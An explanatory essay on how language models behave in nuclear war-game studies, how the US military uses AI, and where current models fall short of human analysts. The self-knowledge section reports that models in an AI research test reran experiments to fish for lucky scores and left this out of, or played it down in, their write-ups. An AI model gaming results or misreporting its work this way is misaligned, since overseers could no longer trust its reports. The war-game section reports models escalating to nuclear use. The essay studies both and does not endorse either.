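A plan that is sound for one day can still make a conflict worse. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and that in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, but researchers have since run similar experiments with newer ones.

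In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match what they had announced. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew this had happened.

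The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a share of the games it played. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for forces on the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten a whole country.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
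| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from simulated accidents, although it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. The models could also choose from eight kinds of concession, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but none of them did in 329 turns. An adviser like that might never suggest that the convoy negotiate with the group or turn back.

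GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios might explain part of the difference. Testers could easily check for a similar effect in a planning system by giving it the convoy assignment with and without the two-day deadline.

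The games also tested whether models could assess an opponent. The models often described each other accurately, but didn't always use those observations in their forecasts. In one game, Gemini observed that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike. It still predicted another threat, and the opponent struck.

Payne's results don't establish what these models would advise a government. The game rewarded winning territory, and no people played it for comparison. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so some of the reckless behaviour may have come from the models playing that role.

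Jensen and colleagues found much less escalation when they asked models for single decisions. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model selected the use of nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, and the threat of using them in 8% to 22%.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. Part of it arises because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. A model that used them on 2% of turns would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games, because 1 − 0.98²⁰ is 0.33. That isn't enough to explain why GPT-5.2 used them in every game with a deadline. Being close to losing probably matters too, and a single question doesn't reproduce that situation.

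The answers in Jensen and colleagues' study were also unstable. The researchers asked each question five times, shuffling the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked a question only once could not tell whether the model would give the same answer again.

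Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect a model's answer as much as the facts of the scenario. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 newer models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. Adding one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. Without the sentence, 17 of the models were influenced most by the chance of success, but with it, 12 were influenced most by civilian deaths.

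Language can also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and only the language of the prompt changes between versions. Jensen and colleagues report its finding that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. A military that tests a model in one language, with a prompt that makes the test obvious, may therefore learn little about how the model will behave in a headquarters.

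### Maven and Operation Epic Fury

Armed forces already use AI without waiting for better tests. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders follow and direct operations. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, calls it the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for this work and reports that its use surged across the US military in 2026.

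Early that year, the US military used Maven with Anthropic's model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. Park and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* report from March 4, say that Claude helped analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets. Anthropic and the US government were then disputing limits on military use of the company's models, a conflict described in the *Post*'s headline as "a bitter feud". In its November announcement about the office responsible for Maven, the Pentagon promised that existing partnerships would continue but did not mention Anthropic or a settlement (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

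Sorting intelligence is analysis, and a ranked list of potential targets is a recommendation. People still have to choose a target, check that the law permits an attack and give the order. Park and colleagues don't attribute any of those steps to Claude. They also don't say how often staff changed the ranking or how often it was wrong. They acknowledge that secrecy makes the quality of military planning systems hard to judge from outside.

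In November 2026 Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who was running the Maven programme, and the website of the office responsible for it named only the office's two most senior officials. A former military official told Vincent that without transparency there is a real risk that people will misuse or misapply AI.

Software that is meant only to recommend can also end up deciding, in effect, without any change to the software. An officer who has an hour to review 12 recommendations can spend five minutes on each, which might be enough to look at the original photograph. With 100 recommendations, the officer has 36 seconds for each and may do little more than agree. Officially, a person makes the decision in both cases. To find out whether the person is really deciding, an outsider would need to know how long reviews take, what evidence the reviewer sees and how often the reviewer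 rejects a recommendation.

### GenAI.mil and the push for adoption

Most military use of generative models is probably more routine than selecting targets. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers such models to the department's 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. That figure is the number of people the platform is for. It doesn't show how many of them use it, or whether they use it to plan operations or edit emails.

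The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, followed this with an AI strategy on January 9. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes its aim of using AI for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. The strategy creates a board that can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless a law imposes it. GovCIO Media quotes the strategy's call to treat adoption rates as "decisive variables". If leaders treat adoption as a goal in itself, high usage may reflect their orders as much as the software's quality.

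### "Super intelligence" as an official term

In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and job titles. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said, "we have moved beyond experimental prototypes," Newsroom America reports.

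The order changed the name but not the technology. Maven remained the same program after its office got a new sign, and Vincent states that the new term doesn't mark a technical milestone. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for something beyond AGI, but under the order an agency could apply the term to any AI tool, even one that does a single narrow task. Readers who see "super intelligence" in a US government document from late 2026 will therefore need to check which system it refers to and what that system can do.

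### Why wide use does not show AGI

Wide use is some evidence that a model has broad abilities. A model that can translate a report, summarise a meeting and help to rank targets does more kinds of work than a route planner, and people probably wouldn't keep choosing to use it if it never helped. But wide use doesn't show that a model can do an analyst's whole job, because a headquarters can get great value from a tool that does only a fifth of it, especially if that part used to take many hours.

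People supply much of what such a tool lacks. They decide what to ask, notice that a photograph is out of date, telephone the engineer and discard bad answers. If the convoy arrives safely, the staff and the software achieved that together, so the result doesn't show how the software would have done alone. Usage figures also leave out the unhelpful answers that analysts delete.

To show that a system can replace people as Gubrud's definition requires, the Pentagon would have to publish how well it handles whole assignments compared with trained analysts, including the cases in which it should have asked for help. The number of people with an account is not evidence of this ability.

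## Where current generative models fall short of human breadth

An analyst's assignment often lasts much longer than two days. Suppose the analyst in the valley stays for six weeks and advises on a convoy every other day. By the third week, a good analyst has learned things that weren't in the original instructions: one shepherd always reports twice as many trucks as there are, the river gauge at the mill sticks, and the armed group stays home on market days. A system that matched a person on the first convoy might be well behind by the twentieth.

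### Learning on the job

Continual learning means acquiring and keeping new knowledge or skill from experience after training ends. People do it without trying. A generative model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so they are the same when it reads the shepherd's fifth report as when it read the first. Anything it found out in between has to be in its context window, or in a memory file that the harness copies back into the window.

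A memory file is much like an analyst's notebook. For a note about the shepherd to help, the model has to write it, the harness has to supply it at the right time, and the model has to act on it. If each step works 90% of the time, the note helps only about 73% of the time. Some knowledge is also hard to write down. Someone who has studied 200 photographs of the ford may see at once that the water is too high, without being able to say which detail shows it.

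Updating the weights during the job would avoid some of these problems but cause others. Training on new material can damage old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and twenty convoys are very little data for a network to learn from. Mistakes would also be harder to undo. An analyst can delete a false report planted by the armed group from a memory file, but removing its effect from billions of weights is much more difficult.

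Better handling of the context window has brought quicker gains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol initially scored 13.3% on the public games in the third edition of Chollet's test. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the history passed 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest messages too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

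Both runs used the same model, so much of its apparent slowness to learn came from the software making it forget. But compaction can also lose important details. A summary written in the first week might leave out a number plate that turns out to matter in the fifth week.

A system that remembers more will not necessarily improve with practice. According to Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, Yingying Guo and colleagues had 32 students play 709 matches of three competitive games and applied the same measurements to four "self-evolving" agents, which try to learn from their own play. Within about ten matches, most people stopped taking the biggest immediate gain and began to look ahead. The measure of looking ahead improved for 11 of 12 players in one game, 10 of 11 in another and 8 of 9 in the third. The agents improved only briefly and inconsistently. Guo and colleagues concluded that the agents reflected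 on their play but could not turn those reflections into lasting changes in behaviour. Such an agent might write "the shepherd exaggerates" in its notes and still plan for six trucks.

Newer models have narrowed this gap. The research group Epoch AI runs EBR-bench, a test based on the board game *Earthborne Rangers*. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, and that they improved almost as much as people did. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage in 2025 would therefore understate what a complete system can now do, although Hendrycks and colleagues might call some of the methods "capability contortions".

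A system can learn more easily from a board game than from the valley, because the game's rules don't change between playthroughs and each one ends with a clear result. In the valley, the armed group can change its habits as soon as it notices that convoys avoid market days, and the staff may never find out whether a detour was necessary. Over six weeks, somebody would have to keep checking which of the system's notes were still true.

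### Unfamiliar situations

In spring 2026, generative models seemed to fall furthest short of humans on unfamiliar tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, in which players explore turn-based games without instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the same standard harness.

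To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Players score higher for using fewer actions, so a system that solves a level by trying everything scores poorly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results in two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the "Provider Adapter" also preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

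| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. TNW also acknowledges that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses were different. In a like-for-like comparison, Astra's 62.7% is still far above Sol's 7.8%. Oddly, low effort did worse than none in the standard harness, possibly because a model without private reasoning has to do its thinking in the visible notes, which that harness keeps.

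With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline overstates human performance because it excludes everyone who failed to finish the level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% on a different, partly secret set of games, so the comparison is rough, but Astra probably outscores an ordinary person even in the standard harness.

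Astra's notes help explain how. For each game, Astra recorded in shorthand where the objects were, how they affected each other and what to do next. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. An analyst new to the valley would come to understand it in much the same way.

These games are therefore no longer a gap. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed goals and the same action always has the same effect. In the valley, goals change and the same action can have different effects. A detour that was safe on Tuesday may be dangerous on Friday because the armed group watched the convoy take it. A player can also learn a game's rules by making mistakes, but nobody should test a bridge by driving a loaded convoy onto it.

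Models have also improved quickly at *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game in which chance plays a large part. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. Chen (2026) found in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that they win at most 20% of runs at the hardest setting. The improvement therefore isn't confined to games without luck, but this game still has a clear definition of winning.

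### Judgement in open-ended work

An analyst often has to decide what a good answer would look like before producing one. After three weeks in a valley, for example, an analyst might have to decide whether a report on a bridge, an armed group or an unreliable shepherd would be most useful. Reinforcement learning gives models little practice at such decisions because they are hard to check automatically.

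In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its employees' own work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. They graded the results by the standards they apply to people, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

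The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required taste or judgement. Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch's style and asked for a graphic, but its chart contained so much information that it was hard to read. A human designer given the same task made a simple chart.

A second round in November had similar results. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

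If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points within weeks while OpenAI's gained none. Neither change is much help in predicting how soon a model will produce acceptable work, because the last few requirements matter so much. Suppose a report has to meet 20 requirements and the model's chance of meeting each is independent of the others.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
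|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how a model could improve for a long time without completing a report, then quickly become able to complete most of them. This has happened with one of Epoch's tasks, basic chart-making, which the researchers removed from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

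Inventing a new method is harder still. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which models had to devise a training technique that improved on a strong existing one. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results.

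Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains that broke the rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique gave no real improvement.

Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper did better, but still fell short of the original. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Even with the right idea, the models had trouble making it work.

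Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested research differently, by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as if for a conference. R&D World reports that they gave it 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections, and criticized its weak experiments and unsupported conclusions. One reviewer called the choice of experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Two papers is a small sample, though a different model in a different harness failed in similar ways.

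The best counter-evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human judges compare the results with a professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the newest models complete substantially more of these projects to an acceptable standard than earlier ones did. But a freelance project usually comes with a client's brief, whereas the analyst would have to write many of the briefs during six weeks in the valley.

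### Knowing one's own limits

A failure does less harm if the system reports it, but training can discourage reporting. If a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Deducting 1 point for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and deducting 3 raises that threshold to 75%. But the penalty only works if the checker can recognise a wrong answer, so it helps least with the judgements that are hardest to check.

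Both models in InnovationEval exaggerated their results. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs will average about 53, which looks like progress.

Owen and Bye found in the transcripts that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures. Sol's write-up did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whatever the cause, the models' reasoning included a warning that the reader needed, so better self-knowledge alone would not have fixed the problem.

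Another failure looks more like ignorance. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. According to Hong and colleagues, Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of a fault in its own setup. If the drone's camera feed failed on a fifth of its flights, a system with the same weakness could mistake the missing footage for an empty road and tell the commander that the road was often empty.

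Asking a model to check its own work may not catch such mistakes. In the November round, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. More capable models can also make mistakes that are harder for others to spot. Claude Fable 5 came first on a benchmark of 91 knowledge-work tasks but fully solved only 3% of them. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. Newer models have since replaced Fable 5, but this pattern is a particular concern for intelligence work, which consists mostly of combining sources.

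Some evidence favours the models. The best teams of forecasting bots now roughly match professional forecasters under a scoring rule that heavily penalises overconfidence. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, when asked to launch a business, gave its own plan a modest 20% to 40% chance of success. In another project, the model recreated a famously difficult literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden and had separate agents check the facts. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, found no major errors.

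But the first version of the course was accurate but joyless, and a later one was childish. Fable 5.2 also gave confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. An analyst needs to be able to estimate the chance of an event and to judge their own work, and these seem to be partly separate skills.

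How much time a system saves depends largely on whether it can identify which of its reports are flawed. If a third of them contain a serious flaw and the system can't identify which ones, a human analyst has to check every report, every day for six weeks, instead of concentrating on the flawed third.

### Engineering problems or a missing ability

On one reading of this evidence, the remaining gaps are engineering problems that will close within months. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 62.7% between spring and autumn in the same harness. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score with no new training. Not long after Guo and colleagues reported that agents could not sustain their gains, models began to improve with practice at *Earthborne Rangers*. Proofs of open mathematical problems and recent progress in robotics also count against confident claims about what models will never do.

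Others think models lack the ability to turn scattered experience into sound judgement when nobody has defined success. On this view, models do well at *Slay the Spire* and ARC-AGI-3 because a game supplies its own measure of success. The InnovationEval results support this view, since the models knew about SDPO but did not match it. So does GPT-6.2 Astra's weak performance at Epoch despite its high benchmark scores.

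The two readings predict different things:

| Situation | If the gaps are engineering problems | If a kind of ability is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A new test of open-ended work | Models start low and catch up within months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 | Scores rise, but experts keep rejecting the work |
| Practice at one job | What a system learns helps with related jobs | It has to start almost from scratch when the job changes |
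| Six weeks in the valley | Advice keeps improving, even after the armed group changes its methods | Advice stops improving after a few days, or relies on outdated notes |
| Human review | Reviewers can safely check less and less | Reviewers still have to check nearly everything |

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains why the difference matters so much for the pace of research. By Amdahl's law, the slowest part of a process limits how much one gains by speeding up the rest:

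$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

Here $f$ is the share of the original time spent on work that AI can speed up, and $s$ is how many times faster AI does it. If AI does 80% of an analyst's work 100 times faster, the whole job is only 4.8 times faster, because people still need the same time for the remaining 20%. Removing the last bottleneck would speed up the job far more than any earlier improvement.

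Results from 2026 support the engineering reading for learning in games and other settings with clear feedback. The evidence on judgement and self-checking is more evenly balanced. Fable 5.2's gain at Epoch suggests quick progress, but the score came from one employer's tasks, and a model that meets most of the requirements may still miss the most important one. Progress is also becoming harder to track, as Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of METR's November update. A fair test would need to run for weeks, and the companies might replace the model before the test ended.

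### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some people in the field think AGI has already arrived. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was here when GPT-6 Astra launched, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. At the same launch, Pachocki described the model as the automated research intern he had wanted. The remarks are compatible if AGI means matching an ordinary person, since an intern is an ordinary person who still has a lot to learn.

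They are harder to reconcile under OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. A company can get a lot of value from an intern but would not usually expect the intern to outperform its staff. Epoch's results suggest the same conclusion, although they come from a small research organisation and don't cover most of the economy.

The claim that current systems are AGI is much stronger under Legg's definition of minimal AGI, which requires only the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Many adults would also fail Epoch's tasks, and the average tester scored below 50% on the ARC games. Someone who accepts that definition and considers notes and compaction adequate memory can reasonably say that the best systems of late 2026 qualify. ARC Prize has a stricter definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently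 as a human can. Astra has shown that efficiency in one kind of game.

Mollick sets the bar at "most human experts" for most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. He deliberately leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most jobs, where computer use is only one task among many. A system could therefore meet this definition and still be unable to replace the analyst in the valley, who also has to persuade a tired engineer to inspect the bridge before dark.
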